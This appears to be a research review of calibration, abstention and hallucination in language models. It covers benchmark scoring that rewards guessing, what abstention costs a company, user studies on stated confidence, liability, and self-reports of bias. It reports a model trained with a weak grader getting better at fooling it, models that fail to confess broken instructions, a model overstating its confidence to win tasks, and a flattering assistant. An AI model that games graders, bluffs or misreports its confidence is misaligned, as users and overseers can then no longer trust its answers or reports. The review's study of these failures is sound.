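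On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. How good this is depends on how often it broke instructions. It failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of all cases, but 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

OpenAI also trained a model with a deliberately weak grader for both the answer and the confession. The model got better at fooling the grader with its answers, while its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI thinks that telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier for a model than inventing a story that convinces the grader. That may not hold when the model simply denies that anything went wrong, because the grader may have to check the whole answer to find out whether the denial is true.

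Confessions have a more basic limitation for decision bias, because a model cannot confess to a bias it has not detected. Suppose a bank's instructions forbid a model to consider religion, but the model approves slightly more applicants from minority religions without detecting this. It could then honestly report that it had followed the instructions. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions occurred because the model was confused or did not realise it had made a mistake. A grader that reads only one application and one answer cannot detect the bias either. It would need the results of a swap test, and training would then resemble Cheah and colleagues' method.

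### Could this training begin in pretraining?

Early in pretraining, a model does not yet make consistent decisions that it could report on. Even a finished base model continues many kinds of text, so it may approve a loan in a document that seems to come from a lenient bank and reject the same loan in one that seems to come from a stricter bank. Post-training turns the model into an assistant that decides more consistently. Swap-test labels collected halfway through pretraining would therefore soon be out of date.

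The general skill of describing one's decisions might last longer than any particular description. Plunkett and colleagues' models got better at describing decisions outside their training, which gives this some support, although common sense may explain part of the gain. But there is little practical need to start early, because adding the skill later takes little data or compute. Plunkett and colleagues used 50 example reports, and Cheah and colleagues' reinforcement learning took about 60 hours per model on a single consumer graphics card.

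Pretraining could still affect how well later self-report training works. If Atkinson and colleagues are right, a faithful report depends on the model already having a mechanism for putting preferences into words when it learns them. They studied post-trained models, so their results don't show when that mechanism forms. To find out, a researcher could take pretraining checkpoints of an open model such as Olmo 3, teach each one the same random preferences, and ask it for the preference weights in a format that a base model can complete.

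The test would need a fairly large model. In the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 experiments, training every layer produced strongly faithful reports only in models with more than 30 billion parameters. A pretraining experiment at the usual academic scale of about a billion parameters could therefore fail even if the idea works in larger models.

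## Do benchmarks reward guessing?

Developers compare models on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has learned to abstain misses points it could have gained by guessing, so developers have a reason not to train models to abstain, even when they know how.

### The arithmetic of guessing

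Accuracy scoring rewards guessing just as RLVR does. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none. On 3,650 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that always guesses would get about ten right and so outscore one that always abstains.

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing beats abstaining whatever a model believes about the right answer, provided the list of possible answers is finite and the grader accepts at least one of them. The chances of acceptance then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a chance above zero, and giving it is better than abstaining. In their preprint, they also imagine two models with the same knowledge, and the one that guesses whenever it is unsure scores higher than the one that signals its uncertainty.

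A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if

p > L/(1 + L)

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A benchmark can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. Giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer ranks models in the same order as giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and deducting 3 for a wrong answer.

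### Ten popular benchmarks

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined the ten benchmarks used by four influential leaderboards. The benchmarks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics, repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam). Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for "I don't know".

The exception was WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, but even there abstaining earns little credit. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6. Model graders can also encourage bluffing because they sometimes accept long, wrong answers, even in mathematics.

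Humanity's Last Exam does record models' stated confidence and reports a calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time. But its main score is accuracy, which a model can improve without becoming better calibrated.

The survey is small, and some of its benchmarks are already going out of use. Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many developers, dropped the MMLU-Pro exam questions from its overall index in January 2026 and GPQA in September, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Many of the newer tests also count only successes. Models are still asked to state their confidence on HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, but the index uses only the share of right answers.

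### The case of o4-mini

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the difference between accuracy and reliability. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare the older model o4-mini with a small version of GPT-5. For the *Nature* paper, they ran both models again, first with the plain questions and then with an added instruction to guess if unsure, because only correct answers would earn credit.

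| Percentage of questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's figures | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| o4-mini, OpenAI's figures | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, second test | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, second test | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

In OpenAI's figures, o4-mini scores two points higher than GPT-5 mini on accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. Even a penalty of a twentieth of a point per wrong answer would reverse the order, giving GPT-5 mini 20.7 and o4-mini 20.3.

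The second test also shows that GPT-5 mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Without the instruction to guess, 43% of the answers it gave were right. With the instruction, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only about six more right, a success rate below 10% on the extra answers. Those few correct guesses were enough to put it ahead of o4-mini.

### Stating the penalty in the question

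Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how a benchmark scores errors and abstentions, which they call an open rubric. A closed rubric leaves this unstated. Under an open rubric, a cautious model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

In February 2026, they tested whether this would change a developer's view of a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The method works as follows.

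1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers are consistent.
3. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

They applied this check to four leading models of the time, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Each cell shows the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | No penalty, unstated | Penalty of 1, unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
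|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy (the first column of scores), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But under open rubrics, it improved all four models' scores at every penalty.

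The result comes more from the penalty itself than from stating it. With a penalty of 1, the check already helped every model under a closed rubric. Stating the penalty mainly made the models more careful without the check, so the check helped less. When Grok 4 was told the penalty, its score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and the gain from the check fell from 0.19 to 0.04.

The small gains in the zero-penalty column come from having a second attempt. Abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalized, so for that case the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of saying "I don't know".

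Stating that errors carry no penalty strongly affected one model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% without the check, so its ordinary accuracy had partly reflected its reluctance to guess.

The higher penalties showed that the models without the check were overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, although the scoring rule was in the question. A model that never answered would have scored zero. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. The models usually abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough.

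### A benchmark that subtracts errors

Some benchmarks now penalise errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced one for Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without web search, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score uses a penalty of 1:

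net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − right)

This is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model failed to get right, so it can be much higher than the share of wrong answers among all questions.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of the questions right, tied for the most, but its hallucination rate was 81%. It was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions, for a net score of about −10. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model would have come fourth by never answering. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

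General ability did not reliably predict caution. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of the questions right, but its hallucination rate was only 26%. This fits Kalai and colleagues' point about small models. A model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough.

Scores have since risen sharply. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best net score, 13, with 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows Gemini 4 Carbon leading in November 2026 with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The November scores come from a new set of 3,000 questions, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new set than on the old one, so the rise from 13 to 54 probably understates the improvement.

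The current leaders reach their scores in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its net score of 46 implies that it is wrong on about 22% of questions, or roughly two-thirds of those it fails to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its net score implies that it is right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%. It abstains or gives a partly correct answer on the rest.

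A low hallucination rate can also hide a lack of knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score. It must therefore get fewer than half the questions right.

### Do the main scoreboards count abstention?

Kalai and colleagues argue that separate hallucination tests have little influence while the main scoreboards reward guessing. Their preprint cites the 2025 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford, which found that such tests had struggled to gain adoption. Artificial Analysis has partly met this objection by including its AA-Omniscience test in its overall index. In January 2026, accuracy and the hallucination rate each had a weight of 6.25%. Since September, accuracy has had a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%.

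These weights also create a threshold. Suppose a model gets 1,800 of the 3,000 questions right and 150 wrong, and abstains on 1,050. Replacing one abstention with an answer adds about 0.0028 points to the index if the answer is right and subtracts about 0.0042 if it is wrong. Answering therefore raises the model's expected score only if the answer has more than about a 60% chance of being right.

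But that incentive applies only to AA-Omniscience, which makes up 15% of the index. Most of the other tests measure completed work, such as software repairs. Harvey LAB-AA, a test outside the index, is stricter about false details in legal documents. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This removes the reward for inventing convincing details, although a model that submits nothing also gets zero.

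Some developers have started to publish scores of this kind in their system cards, the reports on ability and safety that accompany new models. OpenAI's figures for o4-mini and GPT-5 mini come from its 2025 card for GPT-5. Kalai and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. By contrast, they cite Google's 2025 announcement of Gemini 3, which used accuracy as the headline result on SimpleQA. These examples don't show that reporting scores that account for errors has become standard.

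### Objections to penalties

Stating a penalty for wrong answers tests how well a model follows the rule as well as how accurately it estimates its chance of being right. If a model scores below zero at a penalty of 3, it may have overestimated that chance, or it may have estimated it correctly and ignored the rule. A tester could separate these causes by asking the model for its confidence as a percentage and having a program withhold answers below the threshold. If the program's decisions score much better than the model's own, the model is mainly failing to follow the rule.

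Because a short instruction can greatly change how often a model abstains, it is also hard to infer from a benchmark how the model behaves in ordinary use. GPT-5 mini abstained on 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions without such an instruction and on 1.5% when told to guess. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be. A good score on AA-Omniscience, whose prompt recommends abstaining, therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be as cautious when nobody has mentioned abstaining.

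No single penalty suits every use either. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing an acronym's meaning with misstating a lift's capacity limit, which could endanger people. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. Which model is best can depend on the size of those differences. The table shows estimated scores for two current models at different penalties, assuming each model would answer the same questions whatever the penalty.

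| Cost of a wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better if the penalty is larger. Publishing results for several penalties would let users choose for themselves. Benchmarks could also score stated confidence with the Brier rule, which covers all thresholds at once.

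Scoring that penalizes wrong answers also fails to account for much of what people do when they are unsure. In one AA-Omniscience question, the correct heating value of coal coke is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partly correct and earns zero, the same as "I don't know", although it gives the user far more information. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories are too simple for hedged answers such as "I would guess".

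The most serious gap in the argument is the link between benchmark scores and training. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout development, when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but their experiment shows only that a different score would favour a different method, not that any developer changed a model because of a score. A developer could adopt a new public benchmark and still use RLVR, which rewards guessing during training. The higher scores on AA-Omniscience are consistent with pressure from benchmarks, but better knowledge and separate work on hallucination would also raise them.

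### Is there similar pressure on bias?

Some bias benchmarks already reward abstention. Kalai and colleagues point to BBQ, in which "unknown" is the right answer to many questions. BBQ is part of a safety leaderboard run by the HELM project.

This puts pressure on developers to stop models from guessing by stereotype, but it doesn't test whether a model can recognise its own bias. A model can learn that "unknown" is the right reply to such questions without being able to report that an applicant's religion affected its loan decision. The political tests from OpenAI and Anthropic also score the replies, and predicting its own slant accurately doesn't raise a model's score. None of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's index measures social or political bias.

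Accuracy would be a poor score for such a benchmark, for much the same reason as on factual benchmarks. Suppose changing an applicant's religion changes a model's decision in 140 of 1,000 loan applications, and the model must report each time whether religion made a difference. A model that always answers "no" would be right 86% of the time but wrong in all 140 cases of bias. A test could remove this advantage by using equal numbers of changed and unchanged decisions, as Cheah and colleagues did in their training experiments.

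The Brier rule would also help, though only a little if the model can't tell which decisions religion changed. Such a model would get an average penalty of 0.120 by always stating a 14% chance of influence, compared with 0.140 by always stating zero. A model that recognised the changed decisions could bring the penalty close to zero. But the benchmark would need new swap tests for every model.

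## What does it cost a company, and what does it gain?

In September 2025, Wei Xing, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* that a company whose consumer chatbot admitted uncertainty could not afford the computing or keep its customers. His article, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, responded to the preprint by Kalai and colleagues. Xing wrote that a model has to evaluate several possible answers to estimate its uncertainty, which would make millions of daily queries much more expensive. He also argued that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, users accustomed to confident answers would soon leave.

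Xing calls 30% a conservative estimate and attributes it to the preprint's analysis of training data, but that analysis doesn't estimate how often a chatbot would abstain. The preprint's 20% error rate is for an illustrative example about birthdays, not for the questions people ask a chatbot.

How often a chatbot would say "I don't know" in practice depends on what people ask. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. In the previous month, 50% had used a chatbot for research or recommendations, 39% for writing or editing and 35% for ideas. A request to edit a letter rarely calls for "I don't know". But the rate can be well above 30% on hard factual questions. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 52% of SimpleQA questions, according to OpenAI.

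Xing's evidence that users would leave comes from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, similarly says companies have no real incentive to show a chatbot's confidence, because "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption." Sanders doesn't work for an AI developer, and the article gives no figures for either claim.

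### The cost of running the model

Xing's claim about computing holds for some methods but not others. The table estimates the cost for a 200-token answer, assuming a written analysis of about 136 tokens, the length Damani and colleagues measured for RLCR.

| Method | Tokens written | Cost relative to a plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 200 | 1 |
| Percentage after the answer | about 205 | 1.03 |
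| Analysis of possible errors, then a percentage | about 340 | 1.7 |
| Two answers and a check that they agree | about 405 | 2 |
| Ten sampled answers, as for semantic entropy | 2,000 | 10 |

The last row slightly overstates the cost of generating answers, since the model can read the question once for all ten. But another model has to group the answers by meaning, which adds some cost. A company could also take ten samples only where errors matter most. Doing so on 5% of queries would raise its total cost by 45%.

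Methods that train a model to state its confidence do most of their sampling once, for training. Sampling ten answers to each of 10,000 training questions produces 100,000 answers, which a service answering a million queries a day would generate in less than two and a half hours. After that, each reply needs only a few extra tokens to state the confidence. Abstaining can save money, because "I don't know" uses fewer tokens than a made-up biography.

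### The cost of a failed pretraining run

If a new pretraining objective harms the model, the developer may have to repeat the whole run. For the larger Olmo 3 model, initial pretraining took about 44 days on 1,024 processors, or 1.08 million processor-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, that would cost about $2.2 million. Midtraining took a day and a half and would cost about $74,000 at the same price, so a developer could repeat midtraining almost 30 times for the cost of one pretraining run.

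The largest commercial runs cost far more. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that their cost had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would exceed a billion dollars by 2027. The projection extrapolates from outside estimates, not company accounts. If a run costs a billion dollars and a new objective has a 10% chance of spoiling it, the expected loss is $100 million, before counting the delay to the product.

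Small trial runs reduce this risk but don't remove it. [IDK]-tuning had very different effects on a model with 160 million parameters than on one with 7 billion. Monitoring the loss doesn't always help either, since the models that Higuchi and colleagues trained with detailed tags had a normal loss on untagged text but failed on short prompts.

### How much must an error cost?

Even if the training works and costs little, a model that abstains also withholds some right answers. Per 1,000 PopQA questions, the results that Cohen and colleagues reported for [IDK]-tuning come to:

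| Mistral 7B | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 355 | 645 | 0 |
| After [IDK]-tuning | 205 | 57 | 738 |

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs L and an abstention costs a. The original model is then worth 355 − 645L, and the tuned one 205 − 57L − 738a. Tuning pays if

L > (150 + 738a) / 588

| Cost of an abstention (a) | Tuning pays if an error costs more than |
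|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.51 |

If abstaining does no harm, tuning is worthwhile once an error does about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. If each abstention annoys a user half as much as a right answer pleases them, that threshold rises to 0.88 of a right answer's value. The case for tuning is much stronger on TriviaQA. The tuned model gave as many right answers there as before, so tuning is worthwhile whenever an error does more harm than an abstention.

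If abstaining carries no penalty, the tuned model has a positive value on PopQA only if a wrong answer does less than about 3.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A customer for whom errors are more harmful than that would do better using neither model.

The calculation can also favor one model for users and another for the company. Suppose an error harms a user as much as a right answer helps. The original model is then worth −290 to users and the tuned one +148. But if users notice only one error in five, and the company loses as much from a noticed error as it gains from a right answer, its average loss per error is 0.2 times that gain. The original model is then worth +226 to the company and the tuned one +194, so the company would do better with the original model even though it harms users overall.

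Users may not notice whether an assistant is reliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants used either a helpful or an unhelpful assistant, and at the end both kinds argued for a wrong answer. The helpful assistant was more persuasive when participants could converse with it and had been told the right answers along the way. Without that feedback, the assistant's record made no difference, and participants who conversed with the unhelpful one still agreed with it 48% of the time. A company can therefore earn a reputation for reliability only if users find out when its model was wrong.

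### Does stated uncertainty help users?

A model's wording affects how much people rely on its answers. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of the time when it began "I'm fairly sure it's", and 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's". It is harder to tell whether such wording leads to better decisions.

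In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

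The researchers then had the models write versions of each explanation that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. When they analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, and across the multiple-choice experiments they kept the model's choice 82% of the time.

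People who can look things up may benefit more. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight medical yes-or-no questions and let them use any resources they liked. The assistant was wrong on half the questions. For some groups it hedged a random half of its answers, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were right.

| | Agreed with the assistant | Answered correctly | Desire to use it (1 to 5) |
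|---|---|---|---|
| No hedging | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| "There is uncertainty, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedging improved accuracy by almost nine points, but only to about the level of people who had no assistant. It also made people less willing to use the system. Impersonal wording didn't, but its effects on agreement and accuracy were too small to be statistically significant. A company could therefore choose the impersonal wording and lose little, but that wording would also help users less.

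Calibrated confidence helps users more than random hedging does. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI adviser. Well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of people's decisions by about 20%. High confidence scores made people more likely to accept wrong advice, and badly calibrated low scores led them to reject good advice.

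The form of the display also affects users' behavior. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at detecting errors. Marking it on the relations between statements led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. Some users evidently rely on the display instead of checking.

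### Do people choose the more confident assistant?

The evidence is mixed on Xing's prediction about whether people keep using a product. In the largest experiment, Warren and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta at the time, showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot of an answer about gardening, physics or a drug dose. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, sources, a combination of these or nothing. Participants rated answers marked high confidence slightly more accurate than those marked low confidence, at 3.77 against 3.62 on a five-point scale.

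The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Their intention to use the chatbot averaged 3.58 when the answer was right and 1.76 when it was wrong, and the type of indicator made no significant difference. Trust fell more after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones. In interviews, one participant said a confident error would probably make them stop using AI.

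These results suggest that admitting doubt doesn't have to drive people away, but the experiment's conditions favored honesty. Participants learned the truth immediately, which rarely happens in ordinary use, and they didn't have to act on the answer. Their reactions to one screenshot also can't show how people would feel after a month of low-confidence replies.

People seem to mind a refusal more than a qualified answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that users may prefer an answer to a refusal even when the answer is wrong. Refusals also didn't make users rate the system's other answers as more accurate, so a company may get no credit for its model's caution. Users' reactions varied with how much they dislike unresolved questions.

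Some evidence suggests that people choose a flattering assistant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Agreeing with a user is different from being too sure of a fact, so this supports Xing only indirectly. Fregosi and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their participants found the adviser more useful when its confidence was high, but also when it was well calibrated.

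A model that competes for work may learn to overstate its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (2026) gave a language model its true chance of success on each task and let it choose what to report to a user, who would decide whether to delegate. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true chance was low. Calibration training would not fix this, since the model already had the right number. A company that rewarded its model for winning repeat business could undo the effect of training on a proper scoring rule.

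No result here settles how a candid chatbot would do in the market. Finding out would require a trial in which people use two equally capable assistants for weeks, one calibrated and one overconfident, while researchers record which one people keep using and how often each misleads them.

### Customers who pay for mistakes

The incentive changes when the customer suffers from an error and is likely to discover it. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), people with access to deliberately wrong AI advice almost never suspended judgement. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. When the researchers paid for accuracy and penalised errors, participants sought and followed the advice less.

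Professional users face high stakes every day. *Learning from AVA* (2026) interviewed users of an assistant for policy and development research that abstains when its evidence runs out. They generally welcomed the abstentions for high-stakes work, and one called "I don't know" half of the answer they were looking for. Another said they would turn to Google if the assistant repeatedly refused to answer. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health, compared with 42% for role-play and games.

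Xing accepts this distinction. He argues that in fields such as chip design, where a wrong answer can cost millions, extensive computation is worth the expense. A company could therefore sell businesses a model that abstains when it is unsure, and give everyone else one that answers more often. But people also ask consumer chatbots about drug doses, where a wrong answer can be dangerous.

Companies already offer business customers ways to reduce false answers. According to Axios, Anthropic's guide for developers suggests letting the model answer "I don't know", and Amazon Web Services says that its Bedrock Guardrails can filter out over 75% of hallucinated responses. OpenAI's guide discusses how much accuracy is "good enough" for a product, in both business and technical terms. In public announcements, however, companies tend to promote accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025)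 points out that OpenAI often presents accuracy as a sign of fewer hallucinations.

### Liability for false statements

False statements can also lead to legal claims. Li and colleagues describe how ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian who asked about himself that he had murdered his children, and falsely accused an American law professor of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper report that didn't exist. The Norwegian case led to a complaint under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate.

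In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot that had misinformed a passenger about a refund. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline, not the chatbot's developer, had to pay the award, which was only about 800 Canadian dollars. The case gives businesses a reason to demand reliable models, but puts only indirect pressure on the companies that train them.

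A general warning may be enough to protect a developer from liability. In 2025, a court in Georgia dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. A warning on every page requires no training, but it doesn't help users find the doubtful answers. If courts generally accept such warnings, liability will give developers little reason to train models to express calibrated confidence.

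### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and education. Providers of these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions, and examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

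These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Existing laws against discrimination apply in the meantime.

The accuracy duty doesn't require a model to report its confidence. A provider could declare that its system is right 92% of the time and leave users to guess which answers are wrong. Calibrated confidence would be more relevant to the separate duty to enable human oversight, because the people supervising a system have to recognise when they are relying on it too much.

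Li and colleagues fear that regulators' focus on accuracy could backfire, since people are more likely to stop checking a model that is usually right. They recommend that models also express uncertainty. Some regulators are moving in that direction, such as the Swedish data protection authority, which lists confidence thresholds and human review among its measures against hallucination.

### Would a company let its model report its own bias?

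An admission of bias is more awkward for a company than an admission of doubt. The statement "I'm 60% sure" warns the user about one answer, whereas "Your religion affected this decision" may be evidence of unlawful discrimination. We can only infer companies' reasons for hesitating from their incentives, but at least three seem plausible: such admissions could embarrass them, be used as evidence in court, or lead to accusations of partisanship over what counts as neutral.

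The legal worry is stronger because self-reports are unreliable. Suppose religion changes the outcome in 400 of 10,000 loan decisions, and a model mentions religion in 80% of those cases and 20% of the others. That is about as accurate as the models that Cheah and colleagues trained to mention hints. The bank would have 2,240 explanations that admit a religious influence, and 1,920 of them would be false. Its lawyers would have good reason to object to the self-reports, even if the bank wanted to find the bias.

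Not disclosing a bias gives a company limited protection. An applicant's lawyer with access to the model could find it with swap tests, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. The AI Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An explanation that omits the real cause could make the company's position worse.

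OpenAI and Anthropic have both published scores for political bias, and OpenAI has published how often its model failed to confess to breaking an instruction. In each case the company chose the test and reported averages, whereas a bias report inside an ordinary reply would reach the person affected, at a time the company doesn't control.

A company could instead collect self-reports during testing, confirm them with swap tests and correct the model before release. That would avoid thousands of false admissions to customers. But it would leave internal records of every bias the company found and decided not to fix, and a court might later order the company to hand them over.
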